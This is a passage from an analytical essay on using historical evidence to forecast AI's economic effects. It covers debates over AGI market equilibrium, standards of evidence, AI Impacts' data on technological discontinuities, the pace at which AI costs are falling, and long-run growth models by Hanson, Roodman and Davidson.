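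Byrnes argues that the market for AGI could not reach equilibrium. If an AGI worker costs $10 an hour to run and does work worth $12, to use invented numbers, companies will want more of them. In an ordinary product market, each extra unit is worth less to buyers than the last, so the value drops towards the cost and expansion stops. Byrnes thinks AGI work would keep its value, because an economy never runs out of worthwhile things to do. The cost would also fall as producers gained experience, say to $8 after production doubles and $6.40 after it doubles again. The hourly profit would rise from $2 to $4 and then $5.60, giving companies ever more reason to build AGI workers.

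Byrnes has precedents for this, although most don't come from economics textbooks. Humans went from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion through a similar feedback loop. A cyanobacterium is in effect a factory that builds copies of itself from common materials and sunlight, and it can copy itself in a day. These precedents are well chosen because humans and cyanobacteria make more of themselves, as Byrnes's AGI could. The bacterium shows that copying this fast is physically possible, but not that chip factories and robots could come anywhere near that speed.

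Some economists agreed with Byrnes in the comments. A professor of economics wrote that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Another economist said that the economists they knew understood the possible consequences of AGI less well than random people did.

Other commenters defended economics. One pointed out that a market can be in equilibrium at any given moment even while supply, demand and price keep changing, and that economists know this kind of growth well. This is a fair correction, although it doesn't rule out very fast growth. The same commenter expected shortages of chips and electricity to hold AGI back, because the slowest input sets the pace. Byrnes replied that people or AGIs would redesign products around any scarce part. He added that human-level computing needs no rare materials, since brains do it without them,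 and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. The commenter agreed that the problems were solvable but said the question was then how fast the resources could grow. Byrnes had given a specific reason why the limits wouldn't be permanent, which is better than appealing to intelligence in general, but he had not shown how long they would last.

Later in the thread, Byrnes described the mistake more exactly. In this account, economists believe that certain things don't happen in real economies, and because AGI would make those things happen, they conclude that AGI is not a real possibility. Byrnes concludes instead that AGI is possible, so the economic pattern can break. Logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. But the record of past economic growth is weak evidence about whether someone can build a machine that runs a company, so it shouldn't settle that question by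 itself.

Byrnes also criticised Acemoglu for assuming without discussion that AI in the next ten years would include no new techniques far beyond the language models of 2025. Byrnes thought the assumption legitimate if the paper stated it clearly, preferably in the first sentence. That seems right, since readers could then see that Acemoglu's low estimate depends on a view about AI as well as on economics.

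The evidence that economics training causes the blind spot is thin. Byrnes relied on conversations and on economists' writing, and accepted that experts in many other fields make similar mistakes. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did give forecasts for a world with very capable AI, so they could at least consider it. Their modest growth forecasts might still reflect the habits Byrnes describes, or good reasons to expect bottlenecks.

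### How much evidence to demand

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with a clarification from January 2026, argues for a much stricter standard. Its author uses "evidence" as in evidence-based policy making, where it excludes intuitions and anecdotes, and wants studies that survive wide scrutiny and replication. By this standard, a story about rapid AI progress is not evidence, because someone can always write another with a different ending. The author also urges strong scepticism of new forecasting models, giving the example of local politicians who make optimistic and pessimistic predictions for the same railway by changing the assumptions.

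The author also complains that people use evidence for one thing as evidence for another. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete cover only a limited range of work, much of it programming. Computers can check programming answers, and the author thinks this explains the fast progress there. This is a reasonable basis for distinguishing programming from other work, and it implies slower progress where computers can't check the answers. But the author also called the results "in no way evidence" for progress elsewhere. That would be true only if no cause of progress in programming, such as larger models, helped with anything else.

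One commenter objected that a lot of limited evidence falls between well-replicated studies and pseudoscience. The commenter added that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and without good studies, it isn't evidence-based either. The author answered that there has to be some bar, or even creationists could claim to have limited evidence.

The commenter's best example was a choice between two stocks. One will very likely return 1 to 2%, and the other 0 to 10%. The second is more uncertain, but if every return in its range is equally likely, it averages 5%, compared with 1.5% for the first. Another participant warned that people who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to pick one they have overestimated. As a rule of thumb, if one cause is ten times more certain than another, the estimate for the less certain cause should shrink by a factor of 100. The first commenter agreed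 that uncertain estimates should shrink but pointed out that the uncertain option can still have the higher estimate afterwards. Shrinking an estimate is a better policy than rejecting all evidence below a fixed bar, because weak evidence still counts a little.

It is more reasonable to demand that an argument be testable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables and not presenting a theory that data could refute. An argument can meet this demand without historical data if it predicts something we can check.

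### Isolated demands for rigor

People who make either mistake often ask more of the other side's evidence than of their own. The blogger Scott Alexander called this an *isolated demand for rigor* in his Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagined the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who thought that nothing stays the same, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells ranchers that they can't own a cow because identity doesn't exist. But when he deposits money in a bank, he expects the banker to recognise him and give it back.

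Another of Alexander's examples is a science official who hears that minimum wages help the economy and asks for a stricter threshold for statistical significance. When economists meet it, the official asks for a randomised trial. After they run one across every country in the world, the official worries about unpublished results. Each objection is reasonable, but the official then declares the debate over when a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction.

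Alexander checks an argument by asking whether the person making it would apply it to everything. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who finds almost everything insufficiently rigorous, passes. In debates about AI, an optimist might reject the history of electricity because it isn't about AI, but accept 10,000 years of accelerating growth, which isn't about AI either. A sceptic might say that five years of AI data are too few to establish a trend, but draw firm conclusions from half a dozen general-purpose technologies. Each may have good reasons for treating the two sets of evidence differently, but they need to state those reasons.

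Finding a double standard doesn't tell us which standard is correct, and it may be the stricter one. Unequal standards can also be fair. If twenty experiments have found that a supplement doesn't cure cancer, one experiment that finds it does should get closer scrutiny.

### A test for disanalogies

Four questions help to separate a reasoned disanalogy from a refusal to look at the evidence:

1. What caused the result in the earlier case?
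2. Is that cause also at work in AI?
3. If it isn't, what should we see that we wouldn't see otherwise?
4. Would we accept the same reasoning if it counted against evidence we like?

One claim is that AI will take decades to raise productivity much, because electricity did. According to a March speech from the Australian Treasury (2026), companies had to rearrange their factories before electricity greatly raised productivity. If factories that already had electric power but kept their old layout gained a lot straight away, something other than the need to rearrange them must have caused the delay.

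The speech argues that AI is different in this respect because it reaches individuals directly, citing estimates that 800 million to one billion people use large language models every week. This is a proper disanalogy because it specifies which cause is missing, but it is probably only partly right. A lawyer can draft a contract with a chatbot today, while the law firm may still have to change how it checks work, trains juniors and bills clients before it saves much time. The cause seems to apply to AI in work that depends on a whole organisation, but much less in work that people do alone.

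AI's effects could also be delayed for a reason unrelated to factories. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. If that is the main obstacle, the forecast of a long delay might be right, but not for the reason drawn from the history of electricity.

If companies don't need to reorganise to benefit from AI, productivity should rise soon after people start using it heavily, and about as much in companies that keep their old routines as in those that redesign them. If reorganisation still matters, heavy use should bring only small gains at first, mostly in companies that have changed how they work. We can't tell which is true from the number of weekly users, because it would be high in both cases.

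The last question matters here because optimists use electricity as evidence too. Aghion and Bunel's higher growth estimate, for example, assumes that AI will match electricity's gains. Someone who says AI needs no reorganisation can reject the prediction of a long delay, but must then explain why AI would still bring gains as large as those factories got by reorganising. Likewise, a sceptic who uses electricity to predict a long delay should also expect a large gain afterwards.

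## Datasets of past technologies: sudden jumps and falling prices

The research group AI Impacts studied how often past technologies made sudden leaps, because people disagree about whether AI will improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability. If it does, one project might get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves steadily, several groups will probably have systems of similar strength at any given time.

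AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a *discontinuity* as a jump in a measure of technical progress, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of more than 100 years as large. They also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

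*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends, although the project's main page gives 38 and bases its percentages on that total. Ten events caused robust jumps equivalent to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
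| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
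| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Ships held the Atlantic speed record until 1919, when Alcock and Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this did not affect the record until their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, which record-breaking liners averaged by 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the ocean.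 The missile of 1957 also had to pass a threshold, because an unpowered projectile can cross an ocean only if it is going extremely fast. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

A discontinuity in a technical measure can have little economic effect. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for forty years. But it never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years. Grace's best explanation for why it was built is that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good.

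### From a list of jumps to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. The trends averaged about 0.001 such jumps a year each, and about 1.4% of new data points were such jumps.

These two rates give very different forecasts. At 0.001 a year, the chance of a large jump in one measure of AI over ten years is about 1%. If AI sets five new records a year on that measure, a 1.4% chance at each of the 50 records gives about 51% (1 − 0.986^50). The second figure is probably much too high, because a field that sets records every few months usually advances in smaller steps. The first may be too low, because many of the trends cover centuries in which few people were working on the technology. Even with a good list of cases, a forecaster still has to decide whether to count opportunities for a jump in years or in inventions.

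The selection of trends pushes the base rate up, because the researchers began with inventions that sounded like jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then looked for measures with enough data. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how often similar trends jump. But the researchers followed some trends only briefly and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

Several famous inventions advanced progress less than their reputations suggest. Whitney's cotton gin was an advance equal to only 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate. Penicillin didn't cause even a ten-year jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. The study's two AI trends had no ten-year jump either. Chess programs improved without one from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in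 the previous two years' results.

The size of a jump also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The 2,085-year jump therefore applies only to short messages. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as earlier explosives of the same weight, but it isn't clear that they gave more explosive power per dollar.

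The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. AI Impacts usually assumed that progress would be linear or exponential, and its estimate that the Great Eastern was 400 years early rests on that assumption. But the sizes of British warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, followed a curve that kept getting steeper. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Anyone who claims that an AI system was far ahead of the trend should say which curve they assumed.

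Measuring jumps in years of past progress is also difficult for AI. If scores on a test marked out of 100 rise by 10 points a year, a model would have to beat the expected score by 100 points to count as a moderate jump, which is impossible. The method can therefore make large gains look small in fast-moving fields and modest gains look enormous in stagnant ones. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, for example, the record height had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres.

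### Adjusting the base rate for AI

AI Impacts planned to use the frequency of past jumps as a baseline and adjust it for evidence about AI. If the baseline were 1%, evidence three times as likely to appear before a jump as otherwise would raise the forecast to about 3%. The researchers also recorded the circumstances of each jump, to see whether the reasons people give for expecting one in AI were associated with jumps in other technologies.

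AI Impacts tried the adjustment in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. It judged the base rate of such jumps to be extremely low and found no convincing argument that AGI would be an exception, though it considered the question open.

One of these arguments is that once somebody has built one AGI, they can quickly run a huge number of copies. The researchers answered that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to many machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying could therefore magnify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. This answer is good because it explains why easy copying hasn't produced jumps before.

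Another argument is that AI will start to improve AI. The researchers replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to become dominant. They said a quantitative model of the loop could change their minds if it implied very fast growth. This is a reasonable use of a base rate, since it places the burden of proof on the exceptional claim and specifies what evidence would meet it.

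The researchers were less convincing about thresholds. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough in every situation to be allowed on the road, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. The researchers replied that one kind of process often replaces another, so if this caused large jumps, they would be common. But the flight of 1919 and the missile of 1957, which are two of the ten events in the later list, both fit the pattern. That is a reason to assume a higher baseline chance of a sudden jump when an AI system has to reach a minimum standard before anyone can use it.

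### Hanson's test of lumpy research

Robin Hanson, whose growth model Armstrong criticised, proposed checking whether AI research is unusually *lumpy*, meaning that most of its progress comes from a few big advances. A team that made one of these advances could leap ahead of its rivals. Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that, according to a vast literature on innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and he expected AI to be no different.

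Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such events vary in size, although two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson's test assumed that bigger advances attract more citations. A paper in *Science* had compared disciplines by dividing each paper's citation count by the average for its discipline and year. In most disciplines, these ratios followed the same distribution. For example, a paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 and a paper with 200 in a field that averages 40 both have five times the average, and papers that successful are about equally common in both fields. Hanson reasoned that if a few advances mattered far more in AI than elsewhere, AI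 citations should be more concentrated too. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields but did not calculate a figure for it, so the similarity among most disciplines is only indirect evidence about AI.

Citations may also be a poor measure of how big an advance is. Hanson acknowledged that they might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. A field whose three best advances are worth 100, 10 and 1 would then have the same citation curve as a field whose three best are worth 3, 2 and 1. Hanson thought this unlikely. But the *Science* paper's model includes a tendency for researchers to cite papers that already have many citations, which could make citations similarly concentrated in every field.

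Published papers also miss much of the progress made in industry. A company that finds a much better way to train its models can keep the method secret, leaving no paper to cite. If companies hide their biggest advances, the data could make AI look less lumpy than it is. Hanson suggested that the value of patents might be more directly relevant. Patents cover some industrial work, but a company that wants secrecy won't apply for one.

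A reader of the post gave another reason for doubt. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none alone produced an explosion, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. Research can therefore progress steadily while the capability it produces arrives suddenly, as with the Atlantic flight.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Even without sudden jumps, AI might differ from earlier technologies by improving steadily but much faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a September study from Epoch AI, compared the falling cost of AI performance with the price histories of four other technologies. For five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill, Roodman worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates since 2023.

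*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. The typical fall was slower, at about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the maths benchmarks and 7- to 10-fold on the games.

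Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These are ratios of logarithms. If AI's price falls 13-fold a year, its rate of decline is the natural logarithm of 13, or 2.56. Dividing this by 18 gives 0.14 for batteries, whose price after a year is e^(−0.14), or 87% of what it was, a fall of 13%. Dividing 13 itself by 18 would give 0.72, which would wrongly imply that batteries became more expensive. In general, if AI's price falls F-fold a year and this is k times faster than another technology, the other technology's price falls by 1 − F^(−1/k) a year.

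| Technology | How many times faster AI is | Yearly log rate | Price fall per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed benchmark score | 1 | 2.56 | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.05 | 5% | 15 years |

AI therefore gets as much cheaper in a quarter as DNA sequencing did in a year. The battery figure also agrees with TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), which reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024. That is again a rate of 0.14 per year (ln 100 ÷ 33).

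However, AI's measured prices go back only to 2023, while the other figures are averages over decades that may include slow years. A fairer comparison would use the fastest three years of each technology. The price of AI that achieves a given score also falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. But even the slower rate is a 4.7-fold fall a year, more than twice as fast as DNA sequencing on the log scale.

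Other estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls vary widely but are also high. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Even a 5-fold fall would be about two and a half times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

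### Is a benchmark score like a kilowatt-hour?

People buy electricity in order to do something else, such as light a room. Lighting a room became cheaper partly because electricity did and partly because better bulbs needed less of it, but the price of a kilowatt-hour reflects only the first of these savings. The cost of reaching a benchmark score is more like the cost of lighting the room. It reflects both kinds of savings, since it falls when companies cut their prices and when new models need less computing to answer a question. Comparing it with the price of a kilowatt-hour therefore makes electricity's progress look slow next to AI's. DNA sequencing is a better match for AI, because its price is also the cost of a finished result.

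AI's closest equivalent to a kilowatt-hour is probably the token, a short piece of text that companies use as a unit for pricing their models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. When Zhu followed each model's own price from month to month, prices fell by only 7% a year. But this method misses most of the improvement, because a new model often offers more capability for about the same price as an old one. When Zhu used benchmark scores to hold capability constant, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

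On the log scale, Zhu's two rates are 0.07, slightly faster than electricity, and 0.51, between computing and DNA sequencing, so both are within the historical range. These rates don't contradict Roodman's figure, which follows the cheapest way to reach a score and counts savings from using fewer tokens, whereas Zhu used all the benchmarked models on sale, including expensive ones. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but found no clear rise or fall. Those data included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest ways to reach each score, so Zhu couldn't use them to test the 13-fold figure.

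A benchmark, unlike a kilowatt-hour, can become easier over time, because its questions may end up in the data used to train later models. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated gaps between them, which the price estimate depends on. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 53% to 30% and from 59% to 32%. Under the third, the main method, it shrank by less, and the change could have been due to chance.

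Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two other problems. One was that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. But a subsidy that covered a constant share of the cost wouldn't affect the rate at which prices fall, and even one that grew from nothing to half the cost over three years would only have halved prices, which fell more than 2,000-fold.

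The other reader pointed out that a company using AI for open-ended work also pays for repeated attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result. If an AI answer costs $1 and checking it costs $9, making the answer 13 times cheaper reduces the total from $10 to about $9.08, or by 9%. This is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the 13-fold figure to predict economic effects, because the cost of checking may fall much more slowly.

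Comparisons with past technologies can therefore make AI look ordinary or exceptional. Its chess ratings rose for 34 years without a ten-year jump, while the cost of reaching a benchmark score has fallen faster than the price of any of the four other technologies did on average. These findings are compatible because a discontinuity is a departure from the trend, so a price that falls steadily by 13-fold a year never counts as one. Individual benchmarks are less regular. According to TechSpot, costs on the FrontierMath benchmark changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. That drop could count as a large jump compared with the flat period before it, but it would look much smaller against a trend of 13-fold yearly declines.

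## Long-run records of economic growth

The choice of trend matters even more for economic growth than for benchmark costs. A forecaster who extends the last 150 years of steady growth in US income per head will expect it to continue at about 2% a year. One who extends the last ten thousand years of world output, whose growth has accelerated, may expect growth to explode within decades.

The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* shows the acceleration by listing how long world output took to double each time, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong.

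| Doubling complete by | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Every doubling since 1975 has taken more than 15 years. The two kinds of forecaster disagree about whether the acceleration has paused or ended.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's growth model, which failed Armstrong's test of imagined histories, treats the past as a few long periods of steady growth with a jump between each. Within each period, or *mode*, output doubles at a fixed interval. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted the model to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. These are the doubling times in the version Hanson preferred, from a 2000 revision.

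| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson then supposed that the next jump would resemble one of these. Dividing 6.3 years by each speed-up gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The date of the jump is much less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed by the time Hanson revised the paper. Another way of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

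Even the new doubling time depends on how the model combines the modes. In a simpler version with four modes, industry doubles output every 15 years, and the next mode would double it every 18 days to four years, approximately. Doubling every four years means growing 19% a year, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. In the only test available, Hanson fitted both versions only to data up to 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version, which forecasts a doubling time of one to two weeks, did worse, predicting 22-fold growth.

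The preferred version also implies that growth is heading towards nearly 12% a year, which would double world output every 6.3 years. After 2000, world output took about 19 years to double. Hanson allowed for a long, slow transition, so this doesn't refute the model, but growth has shown no sign of rising towards that rate.

### Roodman's equation

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replaced the separate modes with a single rule, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

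growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to the level of output. Each time output doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^B. Different values of B give very different forecasts from the same starting point.

| B | Growth rate after output doubles | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Half as high | Output rises by the same amount each year |
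| 0 | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Output becomes infinite at a finite date |
| 1 | Twice as high | The same, but sooner |

The standard forecast of steady growth is the second row. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) argued for something like the first, in which total factor productivity gains a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that this pattern beat exponential growth across countries and periods, even when they started by assuming it was unlikely. Their result doesn't show that B is −1 for the world economy, because total output depends on the number of workers and the amount of capital as well as productivity. But it does mean steady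 exponential growth isn't the only conservative reading of the modern record.

When B is above zero, each doubling takes 2^(−B) as long as the one before. With B = 0.5 that is 71% as long. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take about 14, 10, 7 and 5 years. The total is a geometric series:

total time = first doubling / (1 − 2^(−B)) = 20 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 68 years

Infinitely many doublings therefore take about 3.4 times as long as the first. With B = 0, every doubling takes equally long, so the total time has no limit. Solving the equation shows that the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × current growth rate).

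In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. It predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they apparently chose as a joke. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an older forecast by the historian Henry Adams. Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

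### Data, fit and date

Roodman multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head to estimate the size of the world economy. The main series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), adds depreciation and random shocks to the equation. The shocks let Roodman simulate alternative histories, including one in which the economy takes off by 3000 BC and others in which it still hasn't by AD 5000.

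The best fit has a B of 0.55. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a close match for such a simple model. In simulations starting from 2019, output almost always becomes infinite, at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinite output merely possible. The chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the equation is right, so it isn't evidence that the equation will keep working.

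The date also moves as new data come in. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data moved it sixteen years later. With DeLong's output estimates and the same cut-off, the median was 2022.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to earlier data and comparing its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions based on data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. Every observation since 1990 has been surprisingly low. If the model were right, the surprises would be scattered at random, so this clustering is evidence that one smooth rule doesn't describe the last two centuries well.

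### Does the curve have a cause?

Roodman's equation is a special case of standard growth models, provided that part of output goes into improving technology. This is his answer to the complaint that fitting a curve doesn't identify what causes growth.

Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1 and goes from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 3 × 3 = 9, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation. Technology causes this acceleration because everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plot of land.

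Economist Robert Solow's influential model avoids this result by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman thinks it is more realistic to assume that richer societies spend more on research. But his model also simplifies, by fixing the share of output that goes into each input even as the economy changes dramatically.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread and the energy reaching the Earth is limited. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. Roodman concluded that very long-run growth is unstable and could go sharply up or down, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

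### From growth history to a probability

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) proposes an explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. For most of history, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke in about 1880, when birth rates began to fall even though people were getting richer. AI could restore it, because extra output could be spent on more AI, which could produce more ideas.

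Davidson compared this explanation with several growth models and tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. The estimate reflects a judgement about which models to trust. Roodman's curve alone gives a 50% chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043.

Davidson at first trusted that curve more than standard forecasts of about 3% a year or less, because it used far more data and didn't just assume that technology improves at a steady rate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains why Davidson changed position. Another family of models, called *semi-endogenous*, explains steady growth without assuming it. In these models, each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so technology grows steadily only if the number of researchers does too. The models also produce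 accelerating growth in the era when more output led to a larger population. They therefore fit the period before 1900 about as well as Roodman's model does, and the period since then better.

A reader objected that population had quadrupled since 1880 but the growth rate had not, which seemed to undermine the idea that more minds bring faster growth. Davidson replied that semi-endogenous models predict this, because a growing population is only enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. In these models, growth accelerates only if higher output also increases the number of minds. They predict that growth will slow if population levels off and AI doesn't take over the research.

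Davidson's other reason was that Roodman's model starts from too high a growth rate. It calculates growth from the size of the economy and ignores recent growth, so its median forecast for 2020 was 7%. World growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years, and growth in the richest economies was nearer 2%. Davidson roughly adjusted the model to start from these lower rates. The shortcut formula, with B = 0.55, shows why the starting rate matters so much.

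| Growth rate in 2020 | Years until output is infinite, by the formula | Davidson's median date for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 26 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 52 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 91 | 2110 or later |

Davidson warned that the adjusted forecasts could be too slow if recent decades were unusual. But a model that is off by a factor of two about the present is a poor guide to a particular decade.

The curve also can't show when AI will arrive, because it describes an economy in which the loop is already working. This undermines the argument, made by some people, that growth of 30% is due soon, that only AI could cause it, and that advanced AI must therefore be due soon. The curve might show what happens once AI restores the loop, but even then an AI loop could run at a very different speed from the human one, since people can copy AI systems and may need far fewer resources to run one than to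 raise a child. The speed would also depend on bottlenecks that AI can't remove.

### The quality of the ancient figures

Davidson's explanation implies that growth was already accelerating long before the Industrial Revolution. Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little. Garfinkel traced one influential set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological data that Garfinkel considered most reliable were weak evidence against steady acceleration.

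Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because historians have largely copied and adjusted each other's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, the main source for historical income, drew heavily on one 1978 population atlas for everything before 1500. Roodman used the same atlas.

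Roodman tested the effect of possible errors by multiplying or dividing the earliest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less. This moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But the test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it wouldn't reveal a problem if one important figure were wrong and the figures around it were right.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended the claim that growth accelerated in a long exchange with Garfinkel, showed how much the evidence can depend on the estimate for the year 0. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which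 is much more believable, and the evidence of a speed-up mostly disappears. Christiano accepted that the ancient figures could easily be this wrong.

### One revolution or many small accelerations

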